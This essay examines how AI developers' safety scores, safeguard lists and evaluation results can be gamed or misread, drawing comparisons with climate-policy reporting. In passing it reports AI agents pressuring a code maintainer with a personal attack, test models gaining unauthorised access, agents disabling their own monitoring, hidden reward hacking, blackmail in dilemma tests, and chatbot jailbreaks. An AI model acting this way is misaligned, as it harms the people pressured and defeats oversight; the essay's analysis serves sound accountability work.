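The objection is that a company can raise its score without becoming safer. Suppose a developer has 15 of the 30 points in the White House study and already follows six other practices that it has never described in public. If it describes them well on its website, its score rises from 50 to 70 per cent, although nothing has changed for people who use its model or might be harmed by its misuse. A competitor that spends the same money on better security but does not disclose it stays at 50 per cent.

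In 2024, the transparency index started asking companies to submit reports, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. According to Wan and colleagues, much of the increase came from companies publishing new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For three companies, this information accounted for about half of their points. Some of it only clarified that a company hadn't used human workers to create training data. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers again scored considerably higher.

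For a transparency index, this is success, because the companies became more transparent. It becomes gaming when a company presents the higher score as evidence of safety, or when a safety index gives points for the same kind of disclosure.

This partly applies to the FLI index. Its 37 indicators include whether a company answered FLI's own survey, whether it signed the EU code, and whether it submitted a Hiroshima report. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. But the survey can't explain all of the differences in ranking. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, and xAI also had a bad record on incidents. Z.ai answered the survey but finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

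The Future of Life Institute also publishes advice on how companies can improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the steps, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, might take a few weeks. Others would be much harder, including restoring promises to pause and removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to override its safety advisers. A company could therefore seek a better grade by taking only the easier steps.

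Scoring can also discourage honesty. OpenAI was the only company in the FLI index to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. FLI reasonably recommended earlier testing, but companies that disclosed nothing about this avoided that specific criticism. Governments face a similar choice with methane, because better measurement can make their emissions look worse.

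Scorers can make gaming harder by using evidence that companies don't control. FLI already does this with benchmarks, lawsuits and news reports, whereas Wang and colleagues deliberately used only the companies' own publications. Independent audits would also help if the auditors could see what happens inside a company.

The new laws will make some disclosures less useful for comparing companies. Once California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to publish a framework, having one will show only that a company obeys the law, so scorers will have to look at what the framework contains. AI scorecards could also give the date each safeguard came into use, as the climate tables give the year each policy started. Readers could then tell a company that had improved its practices from one that had only begun to write about them.

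## What does a list of implemented safeguards show?

A list of safeguards shows what a developer says it has done to prevent harm. Readers need more information to know whether each safeguard works, which products it covers and whether it stayed in use.

### The case for reporting safeguards

A developer controls its safeguards, as a government controls its policies, and can report them as soon as they are in place. Anthropic (2026) says that it activated stricter protections, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. It published a report on its safeguards the same month. Testing the danger took much longer. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of biological risk, but found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

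Outsiders can inspect some safeguards too. Anyone with an account can send a chatbot a forbidden request, and an auditor with access to the company's systems can check who can copy the model's weights. Promising specific safeguards may also push a company to build them. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content and block it. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because Anthropic intended the policy to make important safeguards a condition of launching a model.

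Some reports contain much more than a list. An appendix to the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. It covers automated checks of past activity, tests of those checks, protection of the model weights, isolated test environments ("sandboxes"), reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block actions. It also includes a section on "important limitations".

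The report covers three dangers: misaligned models, which act in ways their developers would object to; AI that automates AI research; and chemical and biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), praises Anthropic for disclosing alarming things it could have kept quiet, but finds it odd that hacking isn't among the main risks. Readers would learn little about protection against hacking from even a complete account of the safeguards against the other three dangers.

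### Designed, installed and working

Auditors face a similar problem when they assess companies that handle other businesses' data. In the United States, they write System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, in which a "control" is a measure meant to prevent or catch a problem. Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025), an industry body's guide, describes two types of report. A Type 1 report examines the design of controls at one point in time. A Type 2 report also examines whether the controls worked over a period, typically six to 12 months. Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* adds that Type 1 covers whether the company has implemented the controls, and that auditors test their operation by random sampling.

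Suppose a company has a rule to cancel the accounts of employees who leave. For a Type 1 report, an auditor could read the rule and confirm that the company has a procedure for carrying it out. In another Cloud Security Alliance guide's example of a Type 2 report, the auditor takes a sample of people who left during the period and checks that each one lost access.

| Question | Audit report | How to check a filter against biological weapons requests |
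|---|---|---|
| Is it well designed? | Type 1 or 2 | Find out which requests it should block and whether it could recognise them |
| Has the company installed it? | Type 1 or 2 | Confirm that it is running on a given day |
| Did it work throughout the period? | Type 2 | Sample traffic from every product and month, and confirm that the filter scanned it |

Published AI safety frameworks mostly answer the first question, because they describe what a company intends to do once a model becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic's risk reports also help answer the second, and include some of the company's own evidence on the third. They still fall short of a Type 2 report. As the Journal of Accountancy explains, management makes claims about the controls, and an accountant then gives an opinion on them. If the audit covers how well the controls operated, the accountant also describes the tests and their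 results. AI developers usually publish only the equivalent of management's claims.

Outside reviews of AI reports have so far been more limited than an audit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses one section of the August report. The reviewers worked only from the report, called their review "relatively lightweight" and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

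Anthropic's own model had far more access than METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company let a model called Mythos 5 search internal messages, documents and code, and then had it review the draft. The review found part of the assessment "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published that criticism and accepted it as fair, but the reviewer was the company's own product and so hardly independent.

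An audit of this kind would also not show whether the safeguards are strong enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commission compliance reviews. The expert reviewers of climate reports can't judge adequacy either.

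### Eleven months without a filter

When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had activated its stricter safeguards the previous May, its filters against biological weapons had never run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges before the gap ended in April 2026. The Next Web, summarising the August report, traces the problem to a setting intended for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so the unfiltered exchanges never reached reviewers.

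A Type 1 report could easily have missed this, because the filter was installed and an auditor who tried it on the public product might have found it working well. A Type 2 report would have caught the gap only if the auditor had sampled the contractor platforms. Anthropic now says that its February *Risk Report* (2026) did not consider those platforms as a source of risk, so an auditor who relied on the company's list of systems to test would have skipped them too. Sampling the filter's log would not have revealed the gap, because the unfiltered exchanges were not recorded there. The auditor would have needed a separate record of all traffic, such as the raw transcripts.

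Sample size also matters. A random sample of 100 exchanges has less than a 1 per cent chance of missing the problem if 5 per cent of exchanges bypass a filter (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006), but about a 90 per cent chance if only one in 1,000 does. Auditors can find small gaps more efficiently by taking a separate sample from each product.

Anthropic later used another of its models to search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests for weaknesses, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. This is fairly reassuring, though it depends on the model having recognised the dangerous conversations.

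The company still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other similar problems were now more likely to exist. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, although rivals' filters could have similar gaps.

Developers sometimes turn safeguards off on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could evaluate them, and a setup mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. There is a good reason to test models this way, but a list of safeguards on the public product does not show what protections are in place during tests.

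Installed safeguards can also stop working. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Long lists and partial coverage

A company can lengthen its list by adding weak safeguards or by splitting one safeguard into several, as governments can with climate policies. Suppose one developer has five filters that each catch 20 per cent of harmful requests, and another has a single filter that catches 90 per cent. The first developer has the longer list but weaker protection, because its five filters together catch about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵) if they miss requests independently of one another, and only 20 per cent if they all catch the same obvious ones.

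A developer can also report how well a filter works without reporting how much traffic passes through it. In simplified form:

share of harmful requests stopped = share the filter catches × share that reaches the filter

A filter that stops 99 per cent of the harmful requests it checks, but checks only 60 per cent of traffic, stops 59.4 per cent of all harmful requests (0.99 × 0.60), assuming they are spread evenly across traffic. Improving the filter to 99.9 per cent would add about half a percentage point, while extending it to 70 per cent of traffic would add almost ten. If the developer reports only the percentage of harmful requests stopped among those checked, readers will not see the gain from wider coverage.

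Harmful requests probably aren't spread evenly across the traffic, because people who want to misuse a model will look for an unprotected way in. If 80 per cent of harmful requests came through the unfiltered part, the same filter would stop only 19.8 per cent of them. Anthropic accepts that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the firms supplying its contractors. Those firms were responsible for vetting the contractors, but many had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

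### The election test

Coverage was also in dispute before the American midterm elections. McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. One of the sources was a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which had analysed 151,872 answers from seven AI services by late October, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

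Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report, says that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. For Claude, the figure was one in three. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers ran part of the study through its API, the interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar.

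If Anthropic is right, some of its election safeguards protect people who use its own website but not necessarily those who use Claude through another company's app. A list that leaves this out would give the app's users false confidence. If the nonprofit is right, either the safeguards were active in its tests or they made little difference to accuracy. The nonprofit's comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is correct.

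The safeguards may have had a different purpose. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes a test of 600 prompts, half harmful requests that Claude should refuse and half legitimate ones it should help with. Two Claude models responded appropriately 100 and 99.8 per cent of the time. The test measures whether Claude follows Anthropic's rules on election-related use, so a model could get a perfect score and still give a voter the wrong registration deadline.

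### Rules that exist mainly on paper

NPR also ran its own test, which shows that a rule may not work in practice. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, so a tester who stopped there would have recorded five working safeguards. After two or three prompts, often including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four of them listed candidates who matched the user's views.

OpenAI objected that the test was designed to produce a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Such requests do seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 per cent of American conversations on its consumer app. But the frequency of a request doesn't show whether the safeguard works when somebody makes it.

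Reports can fail to distinguish plans from working controls. On its voluntary commitments page, Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards" them, a phrase that covers both finished and unfinished work. The climate tables are clearer because governments have to label each policy as planned, adopted or implemented. AI developers could use the same labels and add a fourth for safeguards that an outsider has tested over a period of time.

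### Rewriting the commitment

A company can change a promise it can't keep. In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces public goals that aren't "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them.

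Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found its capability thresholds ambiguous and often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had been slow to act. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards future models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes a further argument, that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

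The argument about competitors is serious, but it applies in almost any situation where pausing would set a developer back, and a promise to pause has little effect when pausing would be easy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding.

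Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. The company says it rejected that approach because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Readers are better off when a company openly withdraws a promise than when it quietly changes a definition, because the change is much harder to notice.

Definitions have changed too, though Anthropic disclosed the changes. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says Anthropic's models may give significant help to relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring the others. He accepts that companies sometimes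 need to relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some revisions may be minor, but a reader who compares two reports needs to know which version each one used. Otherwise "threshold not reached" could mean that the model was safe enough or that the threshold had changed, as a climate baseline can. An outside scorer could grade the company against the version in force at the start of the reporting period and list later changes separately.

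## What do evaluation results show?

An evaluation result shows how one version of a model performed on one test. How much readers can conclude from it depends on the kind of test and on how hard the tester tried.

### Three kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. Tendency tests measure how it behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave, for example whether it lies about having finished a task. Safeguard tests measure how well a developer's protections withstand attempts to get round them, often with a reworded request known as a jailbreak. A developer can publish results from all three, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts on dangerous capabilities, the strength of safeguards, and cheating and overreach by the model.

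| Kind of test | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do the dangerous thing, at least under test conditions | This tester couldn't get the model to do it |
| Tendency | The model misbehaves in at least some situations | The model behaved well in the situations that the tester thought of |
| Safeguard strength | Someone with the tester's skill and time can get through | The protections held against this tester for this long |

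Evaluations that find a failure usually support firmer conclusions than those that find none. One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but even after many failed attempts, another might succeed. In either case, estimating how much real-world harm will follow takes further evidence.

A good result on one kind of evaluation also doesn't always make up for a bad result on another. If a model can give instructions for making a nerve agent, strong safeguards might still keep users from getting them. But evidence that the model never misbehaves on its own initiative would be little reassurance, because the danger comes from the person asking.

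Tendency tests are the hardest to relate to ordinary use, because testers build situations that tempt the model. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including its own, to look for serious misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour in such simulations isn't the rate that customers would see, but such behaviour also occurs outside simulations. Anthropic describes a case in which a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib rejected code from an AI agent, a program that acts with little supervision. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

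Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and their behaviour does not always improve, according to a Google DeepMind study summarised in PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind*.

### One model, two sides of a threshold

Testers call bringing out everything a model can do "elicitation". A light test might ask the model each question once, while a thorough one might give it tools, let it try many times, switch off its refusals and have experts improve the instructions.

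Suppose a developer has promised stricter protections for any model that can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. On each attempt, its new model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task without tools and a 25 per cent chance with them. The share of tasks that it solves at least once is:

share solved = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

| Test | Chance per attempt | Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Against the 50% threshold |
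|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, one attempt | 10% | 1 | 10% | Below |
| Tools, one attempt | 25% | 1 | 25% | Below |
| No tools, ten attempts | 10% | 10 | 65% | Above |
| Tools, ten attempts | 25% | 10 | 94% | Above |

The model is the same in every row. A developer that ran only the first test could truthfully report a score far below the threshold and release the model without the extra protections.

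The formula assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and if the model could never solve most of them, more attempts wouldn't bring it to the threshold. The right number of attempts also depends on the kind of danger. A hacker can see immediately whether an attack worked and try again, but someone with ten different recipes for a toxin may have no safe way to find out which one works.

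Real scores also depend on the set-up. CodeSOTA, a website about AI benchmarks, reports that one model scored 69 per cent on a coding test alone and 81 per cent with agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model would have reached a 75 per cent threshold only with the scaffolding. The research group Epoch AI runs the same test, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports a significant upgrade to the group's scaffolding in February 2026. Readers who compare scores from before and after the upgrade could therefore mistake better scaffolding for a better model.

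Developers don't always know whether they have tested a model hard enough to find out what it can do. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks, but said it was not highly confident in how well it had elicited the relevant abilities. This admission is useful because light testing is the easiest way to game a capability test. It takes less work than thorough testing, gives the more convenient answer and requires no false statement. To judge a finding of "no dangerous capability", a reader needs to know at least which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, how long the experts worked on it and whether it was free to refuse, since refusing a dangerous task can look like being unable to do it.

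### Choosing what to publish

Test scores vary from run to run, so a developer can run a test several times and publish the best result. If a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs, the best of five runs will average about 92.3 per cent. A developer can also test one version of a model and release another, perhaps one with later training that weakened its refusals.

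The choice of test can make a much bigger difference. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several safety tests for AI agents on models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the tests covered the same 18 models and ranked them very differently. The table shows four of these models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Leaving harmful tasks undone (AgentHarm) | Resisting planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Recognising harmless actions as harmless (R-Judge) |
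|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on the first test and the worst on the third. The first test scores how much of a harmful task a model completes and gives no separate credit for refusing, so a model that attempts the task and fails can score as well as one that refuses. This may explain part of Llama's result, since it is a small model. The researchers point out that the tests measure different things, so the disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. But if a developer publishes only its best score, readers can't tell how the model did on the other tests.

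Results also depend on the scoring rule. R-Judge tests whether a model can read records of what an agent did and judge whether each was safe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Of the 571 records, 52.7 per cent are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" would be right 52.7 per cent of the time and catch every unsafe record. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although the program can't tell safe records from unsafe ones. Its balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe records, would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

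Refusal tests have a similar weakness. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a third, which measures whether they refuse harmless ones (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A developer could raise the first two scores by making its model refuse almost everything, and readers would notice only if the developer also published the third.

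Developers sometimes say they have tested a model but publish no results. In April 2025, Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it had not yet published a model card, the document in which developers usually give such results. Until a card appears, a statement like Google's is only an action report.

A developer can also change the threshold, as Anthropic did for biological and chemical weapons. It may have a good reason, such as finding that the original threshold measured the wrong thing, but a change made after the score is known deserves suspicion. One remedy is to write down the test, threshold and scoring rule beforehand and give someone else a dated copy. Wang, Han and colleagues wrote down their rules before each stage of their study. They still describe all their analyses as exploratory, because nobody else had timestamped those notes and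 they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. Few developers apply that standard to their own safety claims.

### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on material that resembles the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of material, then recorded how often it did something unethical in fictional dilemmas where it could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

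| Training material | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a *user* facing an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows have about the same score, but they differed on separate automated audits that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audits. The model trained on advice did better on them, although it learned from only about 1/28 as much material as the model in the row above.

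On the test alone, the training on similar dilemmas seemed to have almost eliminated the problem. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. This had already happened with one product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate was near zero after training on such dilemmas, but in other kinds of situations it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models.

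Training close to a test isn't always gaming. The researchers consider it sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, where the test covers nearly the whole problem. Their dilemmas, however, were meant to represent a much broader problem. The advice result isn't fully independent of the test either, because the team tried many sets of training material and could see how each did on it. The advice training's better result on the separate audits is therefore the stronger evidence, though Anthropic ran those audits too.

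Models can also learn a test by accident. SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that Epoch AI reruns, contains 500 real bugs from public software projects, which a model must fix without seeing the checks that grade its work. Developers train models on public code, so the answers can end up in the training data. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the test.

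OpenAI used one model to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. Another warning sign was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case using memorized details of the software.

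The test also had the opposite fault of rejecting some correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 tasks. One check, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned. Such mistakes make a model look less skilled than it is, which on a test for dangerous abilities would make it look safer.

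OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws its earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, after an audit estimated that about 30 per cent of the test's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model scoring 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the test. Some checks were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI's criticism doesn't look like an excuse for disappointing scores, because the scores were rising, and Epoch AI also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

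### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores improve as models become more capable, even if the developer does no safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in its title to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 ordinary tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning. They combined the test results using principal component analysis, which finds the one scale on which the models differ most. Then they checked whether models with high capability scores also ranked high on safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the two rankings were identical, while a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

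| Safety test | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, where the text contains the answer | It answers without bias | 76.8% |
| BBQ, where the text leaves the answer open | It answers without bias | −37.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | It resists attempts to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
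| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity questions | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests the paper examined were closely correlated with capability. For comparison, it cites a correlation of 81.5 per cent between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing.

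How testers calculate a score can decide which group it falls into. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it assigns 70 per cent confidence to an answer. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when the model gets more answers right. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure that isolates calibration.

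A safety property closely tied to capability can still be valuable. If larger models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. Problems arise when a developer presents the improvement as a result of its safety work, or as a sign that the model is safer overall. In the biosecurity row, the growth in ability that improved TruthfulQA scores also gave models more dangerous knowledge.

These correlations describe a particular set of models from 2024, and they can change a lot. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between general knowledge and one of their R-Judge scores when they had data on nine models, but only 0.16 with 20 models. They also found that another safety score, AgentHarm, seems to measure something beyond general knowledge. Models that did well on it tended to resist jailbreaks in a separate test, even after the researchers adjusted for knowledge. That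 correlation was 0.72, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.17 to 0.97.

Later work suggests that the names of safety tests are still a problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, the bias test in the table above, were closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Two years earlier, Ren and colleagues had criticised Google DeepMind for using part of BBQ in this way.

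### When the figure improves and the behaviour gets worse

In the examples so far, a score rose while the behaviour stayed the same or improved less than it seemed to. Google found a case in which the behaviour got worse.

During training, a program rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model can learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work properly. This is called reward hacking. Researchers can often spot it in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

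Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

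Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run with the penalty was small and wasn't part of any released model, so it isn't evidence about how Gemini 4 behaves. But it shows how a developer could report a 61 per cent improvement in good faith while the model was cheating more. Google cites it to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

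Cheng also points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. Even a full set of good results covers only the problems that someone has already built a test for.

### The case for evaluations

People found most of these faults by rerunning evaluations, which is a strong argument for using them. Wang, Han and colleagues, who are independent researchers, could test models from nine organisations with the benchmarks' official code. Desai and colleagues published their models' answers so that others can check the scoring. A tester can give a model the same questions again, or change one thing and compare the results, whereas climate researchers can't rerun a year without a carbon tax.

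Evaluations also make it easier to compare companies, because testers can run the same test on models from OpenAI and Google even if the two companies' lists of safeguards have little in common. The comparison is fair only if testers put similar effort into each model, and the results of a single run can be misleading.

Outside organizations such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR also evaluate models. They didn't build the models, so they have less reason than the developer to stop testing as soon as the result looks good. They can run many tests through the same interface that customers use, but they need the developer's help for others, such as testing what a model can do with its safeguards off.

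Anyone can repeat a public test, but its answers may leak into training data and make its results less reliable. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, but these cost more and readers can't inspect them. An outside tester with its own private questions can avoid some of these problems, because the developer can't train on questions it has never seen. But running the test through the developer's service sends the questions to the developer's computers, so the tester needs either an agreement that the developer won't keep them or a steady supply of new questions.

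## Can an AI developer demonstrate that it has reduced risk?

A developer could demonstrate that it has reduced a common harm, such as wrong answers about voting. For rare catastrophes, the published evidence falls far short of a demonstration. The definition shows why:

risk reduction = risk without the measure − risk with the measure

When a company switches on a filter, it cannot observe what would have happened with the filter off. The risk without the filter is therefore always an estimate, like a government's forecast of its emissions without climate policy.

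A company can sometimes estimate a filter's effect very well by switching it on for a random half of its users and comparing them with the other half. This would work for a filter that catches wrong voting dates, because such mistakes are common enough to count. For a filter meant to prevent biological attacks, the experiment would be reckless, and probably uninformative too, since most likely nobody in either half would carry out an attack.

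Anthropic came close to running this experiment by accident, when its filters against biological weapons were off for 11 months on its contractors' platforms. Staff who later read the flagged conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, so there was no visible harm for the filters to have reduced, and Anthropic can't use those months to put a figure on their benefit. The filters could still be worth having, because contractors aren't typical attackers and stopping one attack in ten years might justify running them.

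### No tonne of risk

Governments at least count emissions in the same unit. Under the Paris rules, a tonne of methane generally counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on the warming each causes over 100 years. Over 20 years, it would count as about 84. The 100-year period is a convention, but anyone can add up countries' totals because the countries share that convention and their counting methods.

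AI developers could agree on a unit too, perhaps the expected number of deaths per year. It would leave out harms such as stolen data and rigged elections, but a crude unit might be better than none. Estimating the number would be harder. One expert might put the annual chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and no measurement made this year could show which estimate was closer.

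Anthropic rates its risks in words. In February 2026, it called the risk from AI that automates research "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage by its models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new types of such weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic is candid about the uncertainty, but readers can't use these labels to calculate how much a risk has fallen.

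They also can't always tell what a change of label means. In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after several incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty. Senior staff disagreed about the decision. A numerical estimate with a range could have shown separately whether the risk had grown and whether the company had become less sure of its estimate.

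### Zero failures in 10,000 attempts

Developers can put numbers on some parts of the problem, such as how often a filter fails. But even a perfect test leaves more room for failure than it seems to. In an invented example, a developer sends 10,000 forbidden requests to a model, and its safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. The developer can then look for the failure rate at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

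(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

If the safeguards failed more often than about 3 times in 10,000, the developer would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in its test. Statisticians call that rate the 95 per cent upper bound. At that rate, a million such attempts in a year would produce about 300 successes. The real number may be zero, but the developer can't establish that from the test.

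The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The attempts are independent.** If the 10,000 requests are rewordings of 100 basic tricks, and each trick either always works or never does, the developer has really run 100 trials. The bound rises to about 3 in 100.
- **The test requests resemble real ones.** Attackers look for the requests most likely to work, and they may share what they find.
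- **The tester notices every failure.** If an automated grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.
- **The failure rate stays the same.** An update to the model or the filter could change it.

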